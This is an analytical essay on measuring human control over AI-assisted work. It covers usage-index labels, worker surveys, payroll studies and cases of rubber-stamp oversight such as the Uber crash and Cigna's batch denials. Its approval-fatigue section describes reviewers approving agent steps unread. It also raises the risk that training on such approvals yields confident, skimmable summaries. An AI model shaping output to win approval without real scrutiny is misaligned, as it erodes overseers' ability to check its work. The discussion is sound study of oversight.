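The Index classifies conversations by their form, which is weak evidence of who controlled the work. Suppose a claims examiner pastes a claim file into Claude, asks for a decision letter, and then spends twenty minutes checking the draft against the policy and rewriting half of it. The Index counts this as automation because her request is directive. If a colleague asks for a letter, then for a friendlier tone and a shorter version, and sends the result without opening the claim file, his conversation is task iteration and counts as augmentation. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what users did with Claude's answers after the chat.

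Anthropic distinguishes automation from autonomy. A request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation, but it leaves Claude few decisions to make. Collaborative work can also leave many decisions to the AI, as in the trial where analysts could discuss every choice with an agent but still mostly adopted preferences that a coin flip had given it.

The labels are even weaker evidence about demand for labour, which depends on how many claims arrive as well as on how examiners use Claude. Also, only 46 per cent of chats in November 2025 were for work, and the rest were for coursework or personal use.

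The 52 per cent augmentation share includes conversations in which a person asks Claude to explain something and reviews nothing, so it is not a measure of human control. Some readers treat it as one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, a trade-press article, said the figure meant that users were reviewing outputs and making final decisions.

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) used the Index's public data on 3,364 tasks and concluded that 78.7 per cent of interactions were augmentation. Anthropic counts both directive requests (21.3 per cent of interactions) and feedback loops (32.5 per cent) as automation, but Jadhav and Danve counted feedback loops as augmentation. With Anthropic's grouping, the same data give 53.8 per cent automation and 46.2 per cent augmentation.

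Either grouping is defensible. A programmer who pastes error messages back to Claude takes part in the work, but she may contribute only the messages, which an agent can now read itself. Anthropic's boundary has also become less clear. The first edition's example of a feedback loop was a user reporting errors from a program. The June 2026 edition's example is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual, which looks much like the first edition's example of task iteration.

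Jadhav and Danve also wrote that Anthropic had found augmentation to be about four times as common as automation, but the ratio in the first edition was 57 to 43. They concluded that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance human work rather than replace it. That conclusion would not follow even if every conversation had been sorted correctly, because a person who works closely with AI may be doing work that used to take two people.

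Anthropic can benefit from a high augmentation share, which reassures workers and regulators, and from a high automation share in business use, which suggests to companies that Claude will save them labour. It has published both figures, along with data that let outsiders regroup the totals. For good privacy reasons, outsiders cannot read the conversations to check how Claude sorted them. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of aggregate usage data, which gives them some choice over what to measure.

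### What people say about their own use

Asking people directly could show what happens after the chat. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published the results of interviews with 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative occupations and 125 scientists. A version of Claude conducted each interview in 10 to 15 minutes. Sixty-five per cent of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35 per cent as automation. The most recent logs at the time showed 47 per cent augmentation and 49 per cent automation.

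Anthropic gave several possible explanations. It had recruited the participants through crowdwork platforms, so they may differ from ordinary Claude users. They may use other companies' AI for some tasks, or revise Claude's answers after the chat ends. They may also describe their use inaccurately, or see it as more collaborative than it is.

The interview figure is also a share of people, while the log figure is a share of conversations. Suppose 65 people have 10 augmenting conversations each and 35 people have 20 automating ones each. Then 65 per cent of the people mainly use AI for augmentation, but only 650 of the 1,350 conversations, or 48 per cent, are augmentation. Delegating a task takes less of a person's time than working through it with AI, so people who delegate may well have more conversations. The 18-point gap is therefore weak evidence that people deceive themselves.

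The interviews give better evidence of self-deception. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, but many also described moments when AI made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician reluctantly admitted that a software plugin was mostly in charge. People may also have reasons to play down their reliance on AI. Among interviewees from the general workforce, 69 per cent mentioned the social stigma of using it at work, and one fact-checker no longer discussed working methods with colleagues.

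Some of the scientists said that the need to check an AI's output can cancel the benefit of using it. An information security researcher said that having to confirm every detail an agent produced would defeat the purpose of using one. A mathematician found that verifying the output took about as long as doing the work.

For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were more optimistic than others about AI's effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning. They were also as likely as others to say that they learned more with AI.

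The survey does not settle whether delegation erodes skill. Anthropic notes that the answers are self-assessments and that skills can fade while people report learning. In its own trial, engineers learned less about a new programming library when they had AI help. The survey also reached only regular Claude users, so it was less likely to include people who had lost a job to AI or given up on the tool.

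### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring control. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

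On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to around 10 actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command. In Engelbart's terms, people kept much of the executive capability in these sessions, although Claude also had a substantial share.

An overall share would hide this division between planning and execution. Suppose a session involves 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions. A typical user makes 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions, or 30 per cent of the total. She could still have decided everything she cared about, if the other 35 were details that competent programmers could handle differently without changing the result.

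A transcript cannot show how freely the user reached her decisions. If Claude recommends a plan and she replies "yes, do that", the model classifying the transcript could reasonably attribute the decision to either of them. The analysts who followed an agent's arbitrary preferences were also making planning decisions. Users credited with 70 per cent of planning decisions may have real control, but they may also be deferring to Claude.

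The study also measured what the user's expertise added. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise at the task, from novice to expert, by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can be rated an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and notices the case it handles wrongly.

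| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| After running into trouble, gave up without writing any code | 19% | 5–7% |

These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. Most of the improvement in success came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery.

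Training as a programmer mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34 per cent of those by people in software-related occupations showed firm evidence of success, compared with 29 per cent of those by everyone else. This supports the context condition of the co-pilot model, because people who understood the problem got better results from the same agent, but it is less encouraging for programmers whose main expertise is writing code.

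One weakness is that a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, which could make the user look like a novice. The expertise rating would then partly result from the failure. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code, and it left out sessions that ran without a person taking part. Those sessions make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity, and people probably make fewer of the decisions in them. The company has a commercial interest in the finding that non-programmers do almost as well as programmers, since there are many more non-programmers to sell to.

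### The Human Agency Scale

Logs record how people work with the tools they have, which may differ from how they want to work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, also asked 52 AI experts what the technology could do. Workers and experts both used a five-level Human Agency Scale.

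| Level | Human involvement |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent does the task alone |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to do it well |
| H3 | Human and agent are equal partners |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The agent cannot work without continuous human involvement |

The Human Agency Scale rates how much human involvement a task requires, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation describe what the computer does. A higher level on the Human Agency Scale is not better in itself, since a worker may be glad to have a tedious task at H1, where AI does it alone.

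Workers favoured automating 46 per cent of the tasks, most often to free their time for more valuable work. Equal partnership was the most commonly preferred level of human involvement in 47 of the 104 occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary.

The last gap has at least two explanations. Workers may know about difficulties in their organisations that AI experts miss. They also have an interest in believing that they are needed. The survey cannot separate these explanations. The experts' ratings also date from early 2025, before much of the recent progress in agents.

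A preference for partnership is also not evidence that partnership works. In the pooled experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The survey shows which tasks people would willingly give up. An AI company has less reason to ask about that than about which tasks it can sell software for, whereas the Stanford researchers had no product that depended on the answers and released their data publicly.

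### What payrolls show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In the November 2025 version, which uses data up to September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers had remained stable. Employers had adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, not how much they paid them.

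A relative decline in employment can be much larger than the actual fall. If young people's employment grew by 10 per cent in the less exposed occupations, a relative decline of 16 per cent would mean a fall of just under 8 per cent in the exposed ones. Employment can also fall without dismissals. For example, the number of 22-year-old programmers falls when companies hire fewer graduates.

The economists compared workers within the same firms, so a general downturn at a technology company would not produce the result. They found the same pattern when they excluded technology firms and when they excluded jobs that people can do remotely. These checks don't rule out every alternative explanation. Suppose higher interest rates lead a company to stop hiring junior programmers, who take years to repay the cost of their training, while it keeps hiring junior warehouse staff. The comparison within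 firms would still show a decline in the exposed occupation, even though AI did not cause it.

Other studies found little effect on employment as a whole. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found that the mix of occupations in the US had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Both results can be true alongside the ADP finding, since people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and Danish employers may have behaved differently.

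In the payroll study, the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Young workers fared better in occupations where people use it for augmentation. If this pattern holds, whether people use AI to automate or augment work makes a difference to jobs.

However, the economists took their measure of automation from the Anthropic Economic Index, so the index's problems also affect their result. Nearly all feedback loops in the first edition were about programming, and Anthropic counts these loops as automation. This makes programming, one of the occupations where concern about young workers is greatest, look more automated. With Jadhav and Danve's grouping, programming would look more like augmentation, and the contrast between the two kinds of occupation might shrink. On the other hand, a label with no connection to how employers use AI would be unlikely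 to correlate with changes in their payrolls. Anthropic similarly says that the strongest test of such measures is whether they capture what happens in the labour market.

The economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026. Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) relayed a news report on the new version, and the main finding still concerned entry-level work. That month Brynjolfsson also said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Both can be true, because total employment can keep growing while one route into professional work narrows.

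*'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Brynjolfsson and ADP's Nela Richardson now publish a live dashboard on the same question. ADP controls access to the records, and striking results bring publicity to its data. The finding also supports Brynjolfsson's argument, which he had made since 2022, that augmentation serves workers better than automation. This doesn't make the finding wrong, but independent economists would need payroll data from another source to test it properly.

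Interviews with employers suggest a similar pattern. In 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, researchers for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies were Anthropic's customers, so they had already decided that the product was worth buying. In *AI and the Job Market*, a newsletter on data and AI, Lorica (2026) concluded that AI is changing work faster than employment and advised readers to watch hiring as well as layoffs. Workers who keep their jobs may experience AI as augmentation even as their employers hire fewer graduates.

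### Amazon's public and internal language

A company can therefore say truthfully that AI supports its staff while it plans to employ fewer people. Critics also accuse firms of deliberately describing automation as augmentation. The best-documented example involves warehouse robots. In October 2025, Karen Weise reported in *The New York Times* on internal documents from Amazon's robotics team. The team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. By 2033, with sales expected to double, the number could exceed 600,000.

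According to Weise, the documents also suggested avoiding the words "automation" and "AI" when discussing this, in favour of "advanced technology", and replacing "robot" with "cobot", which implies collaboration with people. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and gave the view of one team. It denied telling executives to avoid particular terms, and pointed out that it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season.

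The documents are good evidence that people inside Amazon saw a public advantage in the language of collaboration, but weaker evidence that the company adopted it as policy. Amazon has also been frank about AI's effect on jobs on other occasions. In June 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years.

A company may emphasize jobs to communities near a warehouse and savings to investors, because that is what each group wants to hear. The numbers in a hiring plan are harder to distort than the wording, but outsiders seldom see them. If Amazon hires 160,000 fewer people than it otherwise would, nobody receives a dismissal notice, and public statistics don't record the jobs it did not create.

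### AI's share of the work inside an AI company

AI companies have the opposite incentive, because large figures for AI's share of the work advertise their products. In a securities filing that the news site Infobae covered in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

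The figure for code does not show that Claude was doing 90 per cent of the work engineers used to do. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 900, Claude's share is 90 per cent. With total output at 45 times its 2024 level, a human share of one tenth would be 4.5 times the 2024 output, so the two figures alone do not show that people were writing less code. They probably were, with Claude's true share well above 90 per cent, but the total amount of code changed more. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work, which fits the division of decisions in the Claude Code study.

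The research figure is more significant, because leading a project involves choosing what to do as well as doing it. It is also less reliable, because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and whether Claude or its supervisor led a project depends partly on how "led" is defined. Both numbers matter to prospective investors, and although a securities filing has to be accurate, the company chooses which accurate numbers to emphasise.

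Anthropic economists Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. The researchers also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, though people may adopt a tool just when they have more work to do.

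Junior technical positions had become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and managers were emphasising autonomy and judgement more and technical expertise less. At a growing company, a falling share need not mean fewer junior jobs. If a firm goes from hiring 100 people, 30 of them junior, to hiring 200, 40 of them junior, the junior share drops from 30 to 20 per cent while the number rises. We can therefore infer little from Anthropic's experience about what a company with stable sales would do.

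Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to check their agents' work by reading all of it. Employees responded by building tools to show them what the agents were doing, so they were increasingly checking summaries instead of the work itself.

Reviewing had also become the slowest step. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that four-fifths of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person to respond. The median employee was spending 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year before. A waiting agent produces nothing, and the quickest way for a busy employee to restart it is to approve its work without reading it.

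## Case reports and law: humans in charge in name only

An employee who approves an agent's work without reading it has control in name only. Critics of human oversight argue that many reviewers are in this position, and that their presence makes unsafe systems look acceptable and gives the public someone to blame when the systems fail. Much of the evidence comes from accidents and leaked records. Lawmakers have tried to define how much a person must do before a decision counts as their own.

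### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described what automation did to the operators of industrial plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them, but still leave them the tasks that cannot be automated, as Licklider had also noticed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes operators worse at the two jobs they are usually left with, which are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

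Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. She also lacks a sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get this sense, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do so. Emergencies also tend to need unusual actions, so she needs more skill than usual even though her skills have declined.

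Watching is hard too, because people cannot stay alert for rare events for long. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge saw a more serious problem when engineers had installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator. The operator, whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, then had to judge which of the computer's decisions to accept, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

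That goes too far as a general rule, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A claims examiner who estimates repair costs less accurately than an AI system can still see that $40,000 is too much for a kitchen tap. She may also have information the system lacks. The task becomes impossible when she has neither extra information nor an easier way to check.

Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks applies to offices as well as factories. If an insurer lets AI settle the simple claims and sends the examiner only the disputed ones, she no longer sees the routine burst-pipe claims that taught her what a normal file looks like. She can still rely on what she learned before the system arrived, but her successor will not have that experience. Bainbridge reported the same concern about the first people to monitor automated plants, who had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge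 concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training, but an employer who automates to save labour has little reason to pay for it.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argued that people can protect the technology in automated systems, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" forms when the public or the authorities blame an accident on a person who had little control over the system.

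One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

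Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which an operator seemed able to intervene.

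### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) full report on the crash and its summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

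| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg but never identifies her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a crash is imminent and leaves the response to the operator |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it. The Volvo's own automatic braking was also off whenever Uber's software was driving.

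The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. Uber had earlier stopped putting a second operator in each car, and it rarely checked the camera recordings that could show whether operators were following procedures. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

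Prosecutors did not charge Uber. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the operator received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that with only one employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor said the operator had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to respond, so the operator had more control than the people at Three Mile Island. Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming on her phone, although her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another one. But Uber had given one person a job that research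 had long shown people do badly. It could have predicted that some operator would eventually look away, even if not which one. The investigators held both the operator and the company responsible, but only the operator faced criminal charges.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Uber's operator had the means to intervene. Doctors at the health insurer Cigna had much less chance to use their judgement, according to a 2023 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, called PXDX, compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses that justified it. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the system marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a doctor. Former employees said that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the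 patients' files, and one said that signing 50 at a time took "all of 10 seconds".

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 full-time doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

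One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, although his doctor had found the deficiency through that test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews deny nobody care because they happen after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Muney said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, including for care that could harm patients, so many of the refusals may have been correct.

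Even if they all were, the doctors had no realistic chance of finding an exception, because everything they might have noticed was in files they did not open. Each month they received a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. PXDX was a simple matching program, so the case is weak evidence of how well people work with current AI. A language model that read each patient's file might make far better decisions than PXDX, but a doctor who approved those decisions just as quickly would add no more than Cigna's doctors did.

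### Reverse centaurs

Doctorow's *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* describes the opposite of a chess centaur, a "reverse centaur", in which a machine uses a person as its assistant. His example is a summer reading guide that the publisher Hearst distributed in 2025, which recommended books that a chatbot had made up. One freelance writer had produced almost all of the 64-page supplement. A journalist who had once compiled similar lists recalled working with two other interns, an experienced editor and a fact-checking department.

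Doctorow concludes that the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes. He borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for this role. He admits that nobody knows whether the freelancer's employer told him to use AI, but he argues that one person could not have done so much work without it.

Doctorow contrasts this with his own use of AI. He could not remember where he had heard a remark, so he had a program transcribe 30 hours of podcasts, searched the transcripts, and checked the quotation against the audio. He chose the tool, set his own pace, and could have stopped using it at any time. He thinks these freedoms explain why some people enjoy AI and others hate it.

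His distinction adds to the power condition of the co-pilot model, because two people can use the same software while only one of them is in a position to check it. But the freedom to choose a tool does not guarantee independent judgement. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment chose to work with an agent and could question it freely, yet mostly adopted its randomly assigned preferences.

A developer who writes as myndrws explains in *Guarding against reverse centaurs* how a well-meant design can create the same problem. Suppose an AI tool extracts figures from messy documents and makes some mistakes, so the designer asks a person to check its output. The tool does in minutes what used to take days, so managers send it more documents. The reviewer then has far more to check and becomes a "risk-sink" for errors she has no time to find.

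The reverse centaur arrangement may not last. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler sees it as a stage on the way to full automation, in which machines work with a little human help and then with none. If he is right, the reverse centaur's working conditions are a temporary problem, because the job itself will disappear.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a human to oversee them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that none of these approaches reliably protects people, and that they make it easier for governments to adopt bad tools.

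Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly includes cases where they wrongly accepted an algorithm's output and cases where they wrongly overrode it. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment tools to detain people whom the tools recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green acknowledges exceptions, such as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who managed to override many of their screening tool's errors.

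Green also argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed tools. Officials can praise an algorithm for being more objective than people, then answer criticism by saying that a person makes the decision. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm's precision but described it as just a "second opinion" when people objected. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it.

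The clearest example of shifted blame comes from the Detroit police. After officers wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. By his own account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Even a good reviewer could not have made such a tool safe. Of 1,000 matches, 960 would be wrong. A reviewer who rejected 95 per cent of those and none of the correct matches would still accept 48 wrong matches and 40 right ones.

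Green's evidence that oversight often fails is stronger than his evidence that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad tools. The documents show that officials cited human discretion to defend their algorithms, but not that they would have given them up without that defence. A police force under pressure to solve crimes might have bought facial recognition anyway. Still, if a tool is acceptable only because a human reviews its output, the government should be able to show that the review works.

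### Approval fatigue

Green wrote about algorithms that produce a single score or match, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. In an August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons why agents are harder to oversee.

The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user. She wants to finish her work, but she is also supposed to judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate, and her work waits whenever she stops to investigate. At Anthropic, most delays in Claude sessions already come from agents waiting for a person, so a careful reviewer can look like the cause of the delays.

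An agent also produces plans, notes on its reasoning, requests to other programs and messages to other agents faster than anyone can read them. Some of these change or disappear before a person looks at them. The user may be unable to find out even simple things, such as why the agent chose a particular tool.

Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for the inattention that sets in when an agent keeps asking for permission. Suppose an agent asks the claims examiner for permission ten times per file, and she handles 16 files a day. She has to answer 160 requests, or one every three minutes. If one request in 1,000 should be refused, she will see one about every six working days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take 80 minutes a day.

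As the examiner becomes less involved, she loses track of what the agent has done and what it will do next. The operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty when they took over a plant they had not been running. The examiner can stop the agent and read the file, which is easier than stabilising a chemical process, but first she has to notice that something is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems using people's approval. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may produce more such summaries, which would make careful review even less likely. The risk is plausible, but they have not measured it in a working product.

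Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while they are under way. They accept that better explanations and records would help, but a tired person may not read those either. Another objection is that better-behaved agents will need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Laws and safety policies also require human oversight now.

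### How the law defines real involvement

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. As Green notes, the word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human who merely signs. Regulators tried to prevent this. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities issued guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information. In 2020, Britain's regulator said that a decision still counts as automated if a human has only "rubberstamped" it.

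The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which calculates scores for how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get the score explained, because the bank did not have an explanation and SCHUFA would not have to give one.

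The ruling could matter for co-pilots because an AI's draft might count as the decision if an examiner almost always follows it. Courts would still have to settle whether the reasoning applies when one company both produces the draft and makes the decision. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because an examiner who agrees with 98 per cent of drafts may not be reading them, or 98 per cent of the drafts may be right. If regulators treat agreement itself as suspicious, they may encourage examiners to change correct answers.

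Britain has since put its test into statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify what does and does not qualify. It also relaxed restrictions, so organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

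The EU's AI Act regulates both AI systems and how organisations use them. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Employers and other organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a remote identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it.

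Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed it. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for flooded kitchens, so the examiner's system would probably remain outside it.

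American law applied to Cigna, but the case helps show how the European tests differ. The table compares a doctor who signs refusals in batches with an examiner who reads every file but usually follows the AI on borderline claims.

| Test | Doctor signing batches | Examiner following the AI on close claims |
|---|---|---|
| Was the human's involvement meaningful? | No, because she considers nothing about the patient | Probably, because she reads the file and can refuse |
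| Does the decision draw strongly on the system's output? | Yes | Possibly, depending on how often she follows it |
| Does the system's design allow effective oversight? | Possibly, if she can open files and reject the output | Probably |

Even a well-designed system can therefore leave its user in control in name only if her employer gives her one second per file. The duties on employers may help, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check. The examiner's kind of deferral is even harder to regulate, because she can give good reasons for each decision.

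### Reasons to keep a human anyway

Green accepts several reasons to involve a person even if review does not make decisions more accurate. Officials sometimes need to respond to circumstances that no rule anticipated, and people often find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them. He does not want governments to hand these decisions to machines.

One reason is accountability, since people affected by a decision may want someone who can explain it, correct it and face consequences for it. That person could be the manager who chose the system and set the pace of work. Cigna's doctors signed the refusals, but executives decided that the doctors would handle them in batches. Holding only the signer responsible gives executives little reason to change the arrangement.

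Appeals are another safeguard, because a person who reviews only the contested decisions can spend much longer on each, as the independent reviewer of the vitamin D test did. But few people appeal. Cigna expected appeals against only 5 per cent of PXDX refusals. PBS reports that US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them. If 30,000 of Cigna's 300,000 refusals were wrong and 5 per cent of those patients appealed, 28,500 wrong refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

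Human involvement can also make a system more acceptable to the public. Bainbridge expected people to remain part of high-risk systems partly because the public would reject such systems without them. This is a good reason to involve a person who can affect the outcome. But if people accept a system because they believe a doctor reads each file, and no doctor does, their acceptance is based on a false belief.

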